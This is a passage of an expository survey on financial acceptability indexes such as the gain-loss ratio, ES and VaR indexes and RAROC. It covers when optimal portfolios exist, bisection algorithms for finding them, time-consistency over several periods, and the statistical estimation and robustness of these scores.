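With four states there are only sixteen events N. Among the blends of A and C′, the index for state 1 gives a score of 3 to those with at least 24/29 in A, and the index for state 2 gives 3 to those with at most 9/14 in A. These two intervals make up the optimal set, and each comes from a separate convex problem.

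However, the condition only restates the problem of existence, since a joint maximum exists exactly when a best prospect does. It helps when the family is finite, because if each αᵢ has a maximum, the largest of these is the maximum of α. When the family is infinite, α may have no maximum even if every αᵢ has one. This happens on the set of blends in the last example, where each of the quasi-concave indexes has a maximum but the VaR index does not.

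#### The portfolio example

The first version of Righi's paper applies the condition to a portfolio problem. An investor divides one unit of capital among n assets with bounded payoffs, without short sales, to maximise μ(X)/ρ(X), a generalisation of RAROC. Here ρ is a star-shaped risk measure, μ is a reward measure (the negative of another star-shaped risk measure), and ρ is never below −μ. Only portfolios with a positive reward are feasible.

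Righi writes both ρ and −μ as minima of convex risk measures. Each pair of these convex measures gives a quasi-concave ratio, which has a best portfolio by the results of Kováčová and colleagues. The original ratio then has a best portfolio if some pair reaches the highest value over all pairs, but Righi does not show that one does.

Righi's no-arbitrage assumption is also too weak. It requires every *asset* with a positive reward to have a positive risk, and Righi concludes that every feasible *portfolio* has a positive risk. This doesn't follow. If the reward is the average and the risk is the worst loss, A and A* each have a risk of 100, but an equal blend of them never loses, so its score is infinite.

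Both problems disappear if every portfolio has positive risk. When payoffs change by at most c in each state, ρ and μ also change by at most c, because both are monotone and respond one for one to cash. They therefore vary continuously with the weights, and so does the ratio of μ⁺ to ρ. The set of weights is closed and bounded, so the ratio has a maximum on it, and a best portfolio exists without using the pairs. It has a positive reward as long as at least one portfolio does.

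### The gain-loss ratio in a whole market

Biagini and Pınar (2015), in *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure*, examine whether a best trade exists when an investor can choose any trade in a market. They use the ratio E[K⁺]/E[K⁻], which exceeds GLR by 1 when the trade K has a nonnegative average. Every trade costs nothing to enter, and the investor can scale it, reverse it or combine it with others. The best ratio is at least 1 because either K or −K has a nonnegative average.

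#### The duality formula

Their main theorem relates the best ratio to market prices. A *pricing measure* Q is a reweighting of the states under which every available trade has an average of zero. Let Z be the factor by which Q multiplies the original probabilities. The theorem is

sup E[K⁺]/E[K⁻] = min (largest value of Z) / (smallest value of Z),

where the supremum runs over all trades other than zero and the minimum over all pricing measures whose factors lie between two positive constants. If there is no such pricing measure, the best ratio is infinite.

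Half of the theorem takes one line. If Z lies between c and C, then

0 = E[ZK] ≥ c E[K⁺] − C E[K⁻],

so no trade has a ratio above C/c. The other half uses a duality theorem from convex analysis to find a pricing measure that matches the supremum.

Suppose the market consists of A and C′, which the investor can buy or sell in any amounts. Nine units of A and five of C′ pay (0, −750, 1800, 2250), which gives a ratio of 4050/750 = 5.4. If the four states are weighted in proportion to 5.2, 5.4, 1 and 1, both A and C′ have an average of zero, and the largest weight is 5.4 times the smallest. No trade can therefore have a ratio above 5.4, so the blend with 9/14 in A remains the best even when short sales are allowed.

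Bernardo and Ledoit, who introduced the ratio, stated that some trade always reaches the best value. Biagini and Pınar point out that Bernardo and Ledoit's derivation is correct only with finitely many states. Scaling a trade does not change its ratio, so the investor can consider only trades with a mean absolute payoff of 1. With finitely many states these trades form a compact set, and the ratio has a maximum on it. With infinitely many states the set need not be compact, but the argument still works for someone who buys and holds a finite number of assets, because the trades then vary in only finitely many directions.

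#### Infinite in the Black–Scholes model

In the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, the logarithm of a stock price follows a random walk in continuous time and the investor can trade at every moment. The model has one pricing measure, with the factor

Z = exp(−πW − π²T/2),

where T is the length of the period, W is normal with mean 0 and variance T, and π is the stock's expected return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. Unless π is zero, Z can be arbitrarily large and arbitrarily close to zero. No pricing measure has factors between two positive constants, so the best ratio is infinite, although the market has no arbitrage.

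Biagini and Pınar construct the trades that push the ratio up. The investor buys a claim that pays 1 in states where Z is tiny, which are cheap relative to their probability, or sells a claim that pays 1 in states where Z is huge, which are expensive. With T = 1 year, π = 0.5 and an interest rate of zero, the first claim pays if the log price ends more than k standard deviations above its median, and the second if it ends more than k below:

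| k | Probability of payment | Price of high claim | GLR of buying it | Price of low claim | GLR of selling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.309 | 1.24 | 0.691 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0062 | 2.73 | 0.067 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00023 | 4.81 | 0.0062 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.00000002 | 14.1 | 0.0000034 | 10.9 |

Both scores grow without limit as k rises, but no trade scores infinity because every trade can lose, so no best trade exists. The ES index has the same problem with the claims the investor sells, which score 3.60 at k = 3 and 10.9 at k = 5.

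Limiting the payoffs restores a maximum. Suppose the investor considers only trades that pay between −100 and 500 and gain at least 10 on average. A claim that pays at most 500 with probability 1/740 cannot gain 10 on average, so the trades at k = 3 are excluded. The set of remaining trades is convex, bounded and weak-star closed, so every quasi-concave index with the Fatou property has a best prospect in it.

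Källblad proves that a best prospect exists in continuous time without an upper limit on payoffs, but for a different criterion. The investor has a fixed initial capital, can never have negative wealth, and applies a concave utility function to final wealth before taking the worst case over scenarios. Extra wealth adds almost no utility once wealth is very large, so huge payoffs in rare states are worth little. The theorem also requires a related minimisation problem to have a finite value under each scenario, which Källblad interprets as ruling out arbitrage in each scenario.

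#### Finite but out of reach

The best ratio can also be finite without any trade reaching it. In Biagini and Pınar's example, the investor learns which of infinitely many situations, n = 1, 2, …, has occurred, then decides how much of an asset to buy or sell. In situation n the asset either gains c or loses 1 + 1/n.

Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and c = 2. Buying the asset only in situation n gives a ratio of 2/(1 + 1/n), which rises from 1 at n = 1 towards 2 as n grows. Trading in several situations gives a weighted average of their separate ratios, and selling the asset never gives a ratio above 1. Every trade therefore has a ratio below 2, and the supremum is 2.

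#### Existing holdings

Biagini and Pınar also consider an investor who already holds a claim that the market cannot reproduce. They prove that, for any such claim, the best ratio this investor can approach is at least as high as the best ratio without the claim. This is because a large enough trade makes any existing holding negligible, as when the holder of C adds ever more of A.

They consider this economically unreasonable. For example, suppose every available trade has an average payoff of zero and the investor owes a fixed debt. The debt alone has a ratio of 0. Adding ever larger trades raises the ratio towards 1, so maximising the index means taking unlimited risk. A risk-averse investor who maximises expected utility would not trade at all.

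### Doing nothing as the best prospect

The first theorem in this section is consistent with the example with infinitely many situations, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose the investor can buy between 0 and 1 unit in each situation. The resulting prospects are bounded and form a compact set, so an index with the Fatou property has a maximum on it, which the investor reaches by buying nothing. The trade that buys one unit only in situation n becomes increasingly unlikely to take place as n grows, so these trades converge to the zero prospect. By the Fatou property, the zero prospect scores at least as high as the limit of their scores.

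Doing nothing also scores at least as high as any other prospect under every scale-invariant index with the Fatou property, even one with an upper limit, as it does under star-shaped indexes. The scaled-down copies X/2, X/3, … of any prospect X have the same score as X and converge to 0, so by the Fatou property 0 scores at least as high as X.

Righi remarks that most of Cherny and Madan's examples have α(0) = 0. No index that satisfies their axioms can have this value unless it gives every prospect a score of 0, because coherent risk measures satisfy ρ(0) = 0 and the zero prospect therefore passes every test. The remark may arise because ratios such as GLR are 0/0 at the zero prospect, so their value there has to be set by convention. But setting it to 0 breaks the Fatou property.

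Biagini and Pınar call it awkward to give doing nothing an infinite score. They prefer continuity from below, the alternative from the previous section that allows α(0) = 0. Under that convention, compactness no longer guarantees a maximum. In the example with infinitely many situations, GLR would be 0 for buying nothing and approach 1 for the other trades, so there would be no best trade. On a compact set that excludes the zero prospect, GLR has a maximum under either convention.

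A chooser who wants an answer other than "do nothing" therefore has to keep the feasible set away from zero. Removing only the zero prospect is not enough if arbitrarily small positions remain, because the set is then not compact. Under the exponential index from the previous section, for example, the index of λA is 1.05/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks.

One remedy is to fix the budget. Kováčová and colleagues set the amount invested at 1 and measure the profit or loss on it. They justify this by scale invariance, but it also removes the zero position. The remedy works only if no asset is riskless, because a riskless asset that returns exactly the amount invested brings the zero prospect back, and one that returns more has an infinite score.

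Requiring a minimum size, such as an average gain of at least 50, also works. The condition E[X] ≥ 50 still holds in the limit under both kinds of convergence, so the existence proofs still hold. Under a star-shaped index that strictly favours smaller positions, the best prospect will usually have an average gain of exactly 50, so the chooser has in effect set the size in advance.

The third remedy is to measure prospects against a benchmark instead of against doing nothing. Suppose the chooser wants to beat a sure gain of b and applies the ES index to X − b:

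| Benchmark b | A | B | C | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | infinite |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |

With a positive benchmark, the index can help someone decide whether to take any prospect at all. At b = 20, A and C score higher than doing nothing, but B does not. A sure gain of b must not be feasible, because it would make X − b = 0, which scores infinity.

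A benchmark also makes large positions attractive. One unit of A measured against 10 scores 0.44, but two units measured against 10 score 0.52, the same as one unit measured against 5. As the position grows, the score approaches 0.60 without reaching it, so a chooser who uses a benchmark needs an upper limit on size for a best prospect to exist.

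## Computing the best prospect, in one period and in several

Even when a best prospect exists, the chooser has to find it, often among infinitely many blends. Maximising the index directly is awkward because computing even one prospect's score requires a search over levels. Kováčová and colleagues instead fix a level, find the least risky feasible prospect at that level, and check whether it is acceptable.

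### Bisection on the level

For each level x, let p(x) be the smallest value of ρ_x(X) over the feasible set, and let α* be the best score. If p(x) is positive, every feasible prospect fails the test at x, so α* is at most x. If p(x) is zero or negative, the prospect with the smallest risk passes, so α* is at least x. Since ρ_x never falls as x rises, neither does p(x), and its sign changes only once, at α*. The algorithm closes in on that point:

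1. Choose a starting level x₀ and compute p(x₀). If it is positive, x₀ is an upper bound, and the next level to test is half as high. Otherwise x₀ is a lower bound, and the next level is twice as high. Continue until there is a bound on each side, or until M tests have failed to produce one.
2. Test the midpoint between the bounds and replace one of them with it. Repeat until the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε.
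3. Return the prospect that passed at the final lower bound.

That prospect scores at least the lower bound, and α* is less than ε above that bound, so the prospect's score is within ε of the best.

Step 1 succeeds if α* lies strictly between x₀ / 2^(M−1) and x₀ × 2^(M−1). It leaves a gap of at most x₀ × 2^(M−2) between the bounds, and each test in step 2 halves that gap, so step 2 needs at most log₂(x₀/ε) + M − 2 tests, rounded up. With x₀ = 2, M = 15 and ε = 0.0001, the method covers scores from about 0.0001 to 32,768 and needs at most 28 tests in step 2. The published version skips step 2 if step 1 uses up all M tests, even when the last test completes the bracket, so it is safer for a program to check whether both bounds exist.

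The method assumes that the index has no upper limit and that, at every level, some feasible prospect attains the smallest risk. The second assumption fails, for example, if someone may hold any positive fraction of B, which has a gain-loss ratio (GLR) of 1.5. At every level above 1.5, each fraction has a positive risk, but the risk approaches zero as the fraction does. A program that counts this limit of zero as a pass will keep doubling the level and never find an upper bound. A compact feasible set rules this out.

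### The best blend of A and B

Put a share w in A and the rest in B. The blend pays

(−20 − 80w, −20 + 70w, 40 + 60w, 60 + 90w),

and its average is 15 + 35w. For GLR, a prospect passes at level x when E[−X] + x E[X⁻] ≤ 0. This expression has the same sign as the expectile risk measure behind GLR, so its smallest value over all blends shows whether p(x) is positive.

The mean loss depends on whether state 2 is a loss, which it is when w is below 2/7. The expression is therefore

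- (10x − 15) + (2.5x − 35)w for w up to 2/7;
- (5x − 15) + (20x − 35)w for w from 2/7 upwards.

For x between 1.75 and 14, it falls until w = 2/7 and then rises. Its smallest value is −25 + 75x/7. Starting from x₀ = 2, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Level x | Smallest value | Result | Bounds on the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.57 | some blend passes | 2 to ∞ |
| 4 | 17.86 | all fail | 2 to 4 |
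| 3 | 7.14 | all fail | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.79 | all fail | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2.25 | −0.89 | some blend passes | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| 2.375 | 0.45 | all fail | 2.25 to 2.375 |
| 2.3125 | −0.22 | some blend passes | 2.3125 to 2.375 |

The bounds converge to 7/3, where −25 + 75x/7 is zero. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the search takes 17 tests. The best blend has 2/7 of the money in A and pays about (−42.9, 0, 57.1, 85.7). It scores 2.33, compared with 2 for A and 1.5 for B. In this blend, A's gain in state 2 exactly offsets B's loss there, so putting more money in A would increase the loss in state 1 without reducing a loss in any other state.

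Under the other indexes, the best choice is one prospect alone, which is A for the ES index and B for RAROC with the worst loss.

In this example the first test finds the best blend, and the other sixteen only establish that nothing scores higher. Kováčová and colleagues use this in their zero-level version, which computes the score of each risk-minimising prospect and takes it as the new lower bound. Here the lower bound is 7/3 after one test. The algorithm works with any test level between the bounds, so a second test just above 7/3 would complete the search.

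Minimising the expectile risk measure itself would lead to the best blend more slowly. At level 2, the blend with the smallest expectile risk has 7/22 in A and scores 2.30. The share in A reaches 2/7 only as the level approaches 7/3.

### How the method performs

Kováčová and colleagues first tried the algorithm on the two-asset market mentioned earlier, which has four equally likely states. The first asset returns 4%, 4.5%, −2% and −1.5%, and the second returns 4.5%, −2.5%, 5.5% and −2%. With x₀ = 2 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the results were:

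| Index | Best score | Share in the first asset | Tests to bracket | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES index | 0.765 | 55.2% | 3 | 13 |
| GLR | 3.143 | 73.3% | 2 | 15 |
| RAROC (ES at 1%) | 0.821 | 93.8% | 3 | 13 |

Each optimum lies at a kink, like the one at 2/7 above. The payoffs in states 2 and 3 are equal at the ES optimum. The payoff in state 3 is zero at the GLR optimum, and the losses in states 3 and 4 are equal at the RAROC optimum.

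A larger test used ten stocks and 1,000 states drawn from a multivariate Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Without short sales, the best scores were 25.45 on the ES index, 279.62 on GLR and 2.98 on RAROC. Starting from 2, the search took about 4 seconds for the ES index, 7 for RAROC and 22 for GLR. The scores are not realistic, since an ES index of 25.45 implies that the portfolio loses money in fewer than 4% of the states. The test is therefore useful for judging the search's speed and reliability, but not investment results.

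The starting level matters if M is too small. For the ES index:

| Starting level | Tests allowed in step 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | bracket of 16 to 32 after 5 tests |
| 2²⁰ | 15 | upper bound of 64, no portfolio |
| 2²⁰ | 30 | bracket of 16 to 32 after 17 tests |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 15 | a portfolio scoring at least 16, no upper bound |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 30 | bracket of 16 to 32 after 16 tests |

A bad start wastes little time, since even the worst of these runs took about 7 seconds, and raising M fixes the failure. Relabeling the levels so that they fill a finite interval, for example with q = 1/(2 + x) for GLR, also fixes it. The program can then test both ends first, which often identifies a best score of zero or infinity in two tests. But equal steps in q are unequal steps in x, so the stopping rule has to use x. In the two-asset example, the gap in q fell below 0.0001 after 13 halvings, when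 the gap in x was still 0.0016.

Kováčová and colleagues conclude that no version is strictly better than the others. But the zero-level version was the fastest in five of their six comparisons on the ten-stock market, and in the sixth it was a fraction of a second slower than the fastest.

### Distortion indexes

Eberlein and Madan use a different method for AIMIN, AIMAX and the two combined indexes. They start with a portfolio h, simulate many joint returns of the assets (10,000 in their application to 50 stocks), and sort the portfolio's outcomes from worst to best. The portfolio's score is the level at which the distorted average of these outcomes is zero.

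The next step is to calculate how the score responds to a small change in each holding. The response to asset j is proportional to E_Q[R_j], the asset's average return under Q, where Q is the portfolio's worst scenario at its break-even level. The search moves the portfolio in the direction of these responses and rescales it to unit length, which leaves the score unchanged because the score is scale invariant. It repeats these steps until the portfolio stops changing.

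On AIMIN, for example, A breaks even at level 1, so its average under its worst scenario at that level is zero. B's average under the same scenario is −3.75. Every blend that contains some B therefore has a negative average under that scenario and fails at level 1, so A alone is the best blend.

The same reasoning shows that the search cannot stop at a merely local maximum when the investor can buy and sell freely. Rescaling a portfolio doesn't change its score, so the responses have no component along h, and the search can stop only where all of them are zero. Every asset, and therefore every portfolio, then has an average of zero under Q. Stricter levels stress each portfolio further, so no portfolio passes them. This argument doesn't cover kinks, where two outcomes tie, and Eberlein and Madan do not prove that their steps always reach a stopping point. Their method also relies on the distortion,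 so it does not cover GLR.

### Star-shaped indexes

Bisection does not require scale invariance or quasi-concavity, so it also works for star-shaped indexes. The difficult step is computing p(x). When the risk measure and the feasible set are convex, any local minimum is global and standard solvers find it, but a star-shaped risk measure can have several local minima.

Suppose a chooser uses the VaR index to pick a blend of A and C′, where C′ = (180, −240, 180, 180), and wants to beat a sure gain of 60. At level 2 the test allows a loss in one state out of four, so the risk is 60 minus the second-lowest payoff. The risk is −120 for C′ alone, rises to 86 when the blend is about 74% A, and falls to 10 for A alone. A solver that starts near A will stop at A, find a risk of 10 and report that no blend passes, even though C′ passes easily and scores 3.

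If the solver finds a prospect that passes, the lower bound is valid even if the search was poor, but an upper bound is valid only if the solver has found the global minimum.

By the representation theorem, a star-shaped risk measure is the minimum of convex ones, so the chooser can minimise each convex measure separately and take the smallest result. In the example there are four convex problems, one for each state in which the test could allow a loss. But the number of problems grows quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 equally likely states and a 1% tail, there are more than 10²³ problems, one for each way to choose the ten states.

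### Scores that change over time

Many choices are made in stages, with new information arriving between them. Bielecki, Cialenco and Zhang extended the coherent index to this setting. Their dynamic index gives a prospect a score α_t at each date t, using only the information available then and ignoring payments already received. It keeps monotonicity, scale invariance and quasi-concavity, and it treats a known amount of cash the same whether it arrives now or later. It must also satisfy *dynamic consistency*, which means that if a prospect pays nothing today, its score today must lie between the lowest and highest scores it could have tomorrow. *Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures* uses a one-sided version of this condition, in which a position that will count as good tomorrow must already count as good today.

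Dynamic GLR meets the condition, but dynamic RAROC in general does not. Suppose a prospect's payoff depends on the flip of a fair coin. After heads it pays −10 or 30 with equal probability, and after tails it pays −1 or 3 with equal probability. After either result, the average payoff equals the worst loss, so RAROC with the worst loss as its risk measure is 1. Before the flip, the average is 5.5 and the worst loss is 10, so RAROC is only 0.55. GLR is 2 both before and after.

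### Why today's best plan may look wrong tomorrow

Dynamic consistency concerns the score of a fixed prospect. It does not guarantee that the best plan stays best. Suppose a fair coin first adds 100 to an investor's total or takes 20 from it, and the investor then chooses A or B. The investor applies GLR to the total gain since the start:

| Coin | Choice | Average total | Mean loss | GLR after the coin |
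|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | A | 150 | 0 | infinite |
| +100 | B | 115 | 0 | infinite |
| −20 | A | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| −20 | B | −5 | 20 | 0 |

Before the coin flip, the plan to take A in both cases has an average of 90 and a mean loss of 15, for a GLR of 6. Taking A after a gain and B after a loss has an average of 72.5 and a mean loss of 10, for a GLR of 7.25, the highest of the four possible plans. But once the investor has lost 20 on the coin, B has a GLR of 0 and A has a GLR of 1, so the investor wants to switch to A. The investor would still want to switch if the 20 already lost were ignored, since A would then have a GLR of 2 and B a GLR of 1.5.

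The choice changes because the gain needed to justify each unit of loss changes. After a loss, taking A instead of B adds 35 to the average and 10 to the mean loss, or 3.5 units of gain per unit of loss. That is too little for a plan that earns 7.25 per unit, but enough for someone left with a GLR of 0 or 1. Such a problem is *time-inconsistent*. It violates Bellman's principle that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal for the remaining problem, and ordinary dynamic programming relies on that principle.

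### When the best score never changes

The difficulty disappears in one case. A dynamic risk measure is *recursive* if the risk of a prospect today equals the risk of having to pay tomorrow's cash requirement. Without a payment today, this means ρ_t(X) = ρ_t(−ρ_{t+1}(X)). Kováčová and colleagues assume that the risk measure is recursive at every level, that asset returns are independent and identically distributed across periods, that the one-period tests are the same at every date and state, and that short sales are not possible. They prove that the best score is then the same at all dates, in all states and at all levels of wealth. The investor reaches it by finding the best one-period portfolio and reinvesting in the same proportions every period.

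The proof works backwards from the last period. Let α* be the best one-period score. At a level above α*, every one-period portfolio has a positive risk. If every continuation also has a positive risk, adding it only raises the total, so every longer plan has a positive risk too. At a level below α*, some one-period portfolio has a risk at or below zero. Following it with a continuation whose risk is also at or below zero keeps the total at or below zero.

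The result makes the computation easy, but Kováčová and colleagues conclude that investors should avoid such indexes in practice. As a simpler case, suppose someone plays A twice, independently. Under the ordinary ES index, the total scores 0.85, compared with 0.60 for one round, because a good round can make up for a bad one. A recursive version of ES loses this benefit because it stresses each round separately. The total requirement is then twice that of one round, and the score stays at 0.60 however many rounds there are.

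### Carrying two numbers instead of one

Most standard indexes do not come from recursive risk measures, so this result does not apply to them. For GLR and RAROC, Kováčová and colleagues work with the numerator and the denominator separately. They adapt a method from Kováčová and Rudloff's *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018), which was developed for investors who want a high average return and low risk. Bellman's principle fails when these two aims are combined into one objective, but a more general form of it holds when they are kept separate.

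A plan is *efficient* if no other plan is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other. The *efficient frontier* is the set of pairs of values that such plans achieve. The set-valued Bellman principle is that the frontier at one date can be computed from the frontiers at the next.

In the coin example, after a gain, A has a higher average than B and the same mean loss, so the investor drops B. After a loss, A has the higher average but B has the lower mean loss, so the investor keeps both. Working back to the start gives two plans, whose averages and mean losses are (90, 15) and (72.5, 10). The investor computes the GLRs only at this point, gets 6 and 7.25, and chooses the second plan. Keeping only the option with the best GLR after each outcome would have eliminated B after a loss and led to a GLR of 6.

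#### RAROC

For RAROC, the two numbers are the average and the risk π, and the method requires π to be recursive. A plan's average today is the average of its averages tomorrow, and its risk today is likewise computed from its risks tomorrow. Improving a continuation never worsens either number, so the investor can discard inefficient continuations. With independent, identically distributed returns and no short sales, the frontier scales with wealth, so one frontier per date is enough. The best RAROC is the highest ratio of average to risk on the first date's frontier.

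Kováčová and colleagues applied this to their two assets over six periods, with a recursive version of ES at 1% as π. The plan that was best at the start remained efficient later, but it generally no longer had the highest RAROC. They compared it with two other strategies. A myopic investor maximises RAROC over the next period only. A switching investor finds the best plan for all the remaining periods, follows it for one period, then finds a new one. Neither reached the highest RAROC at any date before the last decision, and their portfolios were not even efficient. Reoptimising at every date can therefore be worse than keeping a plan that no longer has the highest RAROC.

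Kováčová and colleagues show that someone who keeps to the plan still has a goal at each later date, which is to maximise the average raised to some power, divided by the risk. The power starts at 1 and then varies with the market, like a changing attitude to risk.

#### GLR

GLR is harder because adding one unit of cash need not lower the mean loss by one unit. The method has to measure losses from the initial wealth, as in the coin example, so the frontier depends on how much the investor has already gained or lost. Kováčová and colleagues solve a family of linear problems with current wealth as a parameter. In their test, the investor started with nothing and could buy one asset only by selling the other short. The best GLR was 0.27 over six periods, compared with 0.07 over one.

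GLR also allows a simpler method, because at a fixed level x the test E[−X] + x E[X⁻] is the expected value of a single function of final wealth. Ordinary dynamic programming can minimise it, and bisection can then find the best level. This takes one backward pass for each level tested, whereas the frontier method finds the whole trade-off in one pass. The simpler method also gives the investor a rule for keeping to the plan. In the coin example, the investor gives mean loss a weight of 7.25 and keeps that weight after the coin falls. After a loss, A is worth 30 − 7.25 × 30 = −187.5 and B is worth −5 − 7.25 × 20 = −150, so B remains the right choice.

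RAROC has no such shortcut, because its risk term isn't an expected value. Suppose π is the worst loss. Today, extra risk in one branch doesn't raise π as long as the losses there stay below the worst loss elsewhere. Once the investor is in that branch, π is the worst loss within it, so the same extra risk raises π.

Both methods require the index to be a ratio of two quantities that can each be carried backwards in time. The ES index is not such a ratio, and Kováčová and colleagues leave as open problems a Bellman principle for a wider class of indexes and the treatment of indexes that are not coherent. For star-shaped risk, Laeven, Rosazza Gianin and Zullino (2023), in *Dynamic Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures via BSDEs*, supply one of the results needed. They study risk measures defined by equations that run backwards in continuous time from the final payoff, which makes the measures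 time-consistent. They prove that a star-shaped measure of this kind is the minimum of a family of convex ones.

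## Estimating an index from data

The scores so far were computed from known probabilities. Usually the chooser has only a record of past outcomes and must estimate the score from it. The simplest method is to give each of the n outcomes a probability of 1/n and compute the score as before.

If the n outcomes are added up starting from the worst, and the total reaches zero after k of them, counting part of the last one, the ES index is n/k − 1. The gain-loss ratio (GLR) depends only on the sum of all outcomes and the sum of the losses. For the distortion indexes, Eberlein and Madan weight the i-th lowest outcome by ψ(i/n) − ψ((i − 1)/n) in the distorted average.

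### How a missing loss changes the score

Prospect A pays −100, 50, 100 or 150. If its losing state never occurs in the record, only gains remain, and the estimated score is infinite on every standard index. The score also moves a lot when losses are present but too rare or too common. In this table, the other three outcomes share the rest of the record equally:

| Share of losses in the record | ES index | GLR | RAROC (worst loss) |
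|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 10% | 2.33 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% (true share) | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In a record of 20 independent outcomes, the share of losses is at most 10% or at least 40% about one time in five. The ES index is very sensitive to this share because it depends on where the running total crosses zero. It takes a gain of 100 to offset each extra loss of 100, so the break-even tail grows by two outcomes instead of one.

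With 60 outcomes, the ES index of A has a standard error of about 0.27. C's true index is only 0.11 higher than A's, and A gets the higher estimate in roughly one record in seven.

Rare losses make the index even harder to estimate. The earlier bet, which wins 1 with probability 99% and otherwise loses 49.5, has a true GLR of 1, but no record of 60 outcomes gives an estimate near that. The estimate is infinite if the record contains no loss, which happens 55% of the time. It is 0.19 with one loss and 0 with two or more.

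Picking the highest estimate adds a bias. Suppose ten independent prospects all have A's distribution, and the chooser has 60 outcomes for each. The highest of the ten ES index estimates will usually be above 1, although every true score is 0.6.

### Modelling the losses that did not happen

In their hedge fund paper, Eberlein and Madan had 60 monthly returns for each fund and judged that estimating a distribution directly from so few points was "on shaky grounds". They instead fitted a family of distributions that allows skewness and fat tails but has only two shape parameters to estimate, and computed the indexes from 1,000 simulated returns per fund. *Measuring and Monitoring the Efficiency of Markets* also uses simulations from fitted models to produce a daily index for equities, commodities, currencies and other assets. A fitted distribution gives some probability to losses that don't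 appear in the data, which keeps the score finite, but the model then determines the size of those losses.

The 527 funds had a median AIMIN of 0.72 and a median AIMINMAX of 0.25. The medians were 0.12 and 0.05 for 27 individual stocks, and 0.13 and 0.05 for ten market indices. Eberlein and Madan warn that the funds' scores are probably too high, because the sample included only funds with five continuous years of data and a positive average return, and because fund managers tend to smooth the returns they report.

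Eberlein and Madan calculated the Sharpe ratio that each fund would need, given the shape of its return distribution, to reach a fixed level on each index. The correlations between indexes that Cherny and Filipović cite from this study are between these required ratios, not between the funds' scores. The required ratios for AIMIN had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.33 with those for the other three indexes, while the ratios for those three had correlations of at least 0.97 with one another. But AIMIN's required ratio hardly varied between funds, with an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The ranking of the funds also depends on their actual Sharpe ratios, so the four indexes could still rank them similarly.

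The required ratios show how much each index penalises fat tails. An extra percentage point of probability beyond two standard deviations raised the required ratio by about 0.058 on AIMINMAX and 0.020 on AIMIN.

Indexes are hard to estimate for option selling, because large losses are rare. Cherny and Madan applied their four indexes to the cash flows from selling options on the S&P 500 and the FTSE, and found that scores were U-shaped in the strike price. The high scores at low strikes call for caution, because a record with few crashes would raise them. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2009), in *Understanding index option returns*, found that the large gains from selling puts with strikes below the market price were statistically insignificant when measured against standard option-pricing models, because put returns vary so much from sample to sample.

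### What robustness costs

A statistic is *qualitatively robust* if a small change in the distribution behind the data, such as a few recording errors, changes the distribution of the estimate only slightly. *Ranking of investment funds* (Rossello, 2015) showed that the estimated GLR and estimated ratios with ES or VaR in the denominator are not qualitatively robust. All of them are somewhat resistant to errors that stay within bounded intervals, and the ES and VaR ratios are the least sensitive to outliers. Rossello concludes that a performance measure need not be an acceptability index, and proposes dividing the median, or an average that leaves out the extremes, by VaR. *A hybrid approach to the discrepancy in financial performance's robustness* (Arcidiacono and Rossello, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven measures and different patterns of outliers.

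Suppose a record of 100 outcomes contains each of A's payoffs 25 times, and then one entry changes:

| Measure | Original record | One gain of 150 becomes 15,000 | One loss of 100 becomes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLR | 2.00 | 7.94 | 0 |
| RAROC (ES at 25%) | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0 |
| ES index | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Median / VaR at 5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the loss of 10,000 is a typing error, only the last measure still gives a sensible answer. If the loss is real, the prospect loses 49 on average, but the last measure still gives it the same score as A. Such a measure ignores a single extreme entry whether or not it is an error, so the analyst has to check the extreme entries before choosing between robustness and sensitivity.

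Expectiles, unlike quantiles, depend on the size of extreme losses. Rossello also stresses that they are *elicitable*, meaning that an expectile is the forecast that minimises the average of some penalty function. An analyst can therefore compare estimates by their penalties on later outcomes. ES is not elicitable on its own.

For the ratio of the average to an expectile risk measure, Rossello sums two penalties, one for the average and one for the expectile. For A with q = 1/10, the true average is 50 and the true expectile is −50, which together have an expected penalty of 11,125. An analyst whose data didn't include the loss would estimate an average of 100 and an expectile of about 64. The expected penalty for these estimates is about 17,500, so later data would tend to reveal the mistake.

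This method can compare forecasts of the average and the risk as a pair, but it does not isolate errors in their ratio. Rossello presents it as a penalty for the ratio on the grounds that division is a one-to-one mapping, but different pairs can have the same ratio. For example, an average of 50 with a risk of 100 gives the same ratio as an average of 25 with a risk of 50, yet the two pairs have different penalties.

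### Coherent and star-shaped indexes on the same stocks

Righi compared coherent indexes with star-shaped versions based on quantiles. The data were daily returns on 93 stocks in the S&P 100 from January 2010 to October 2021, or 2,973 days. The average scores across the stocks were:

| Index | 2010–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 | 2020–21 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES index | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
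| VaR index | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Mean / ES at 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Median / VaR at 5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mean gain / mean loss | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Median gain / VaR of losses | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

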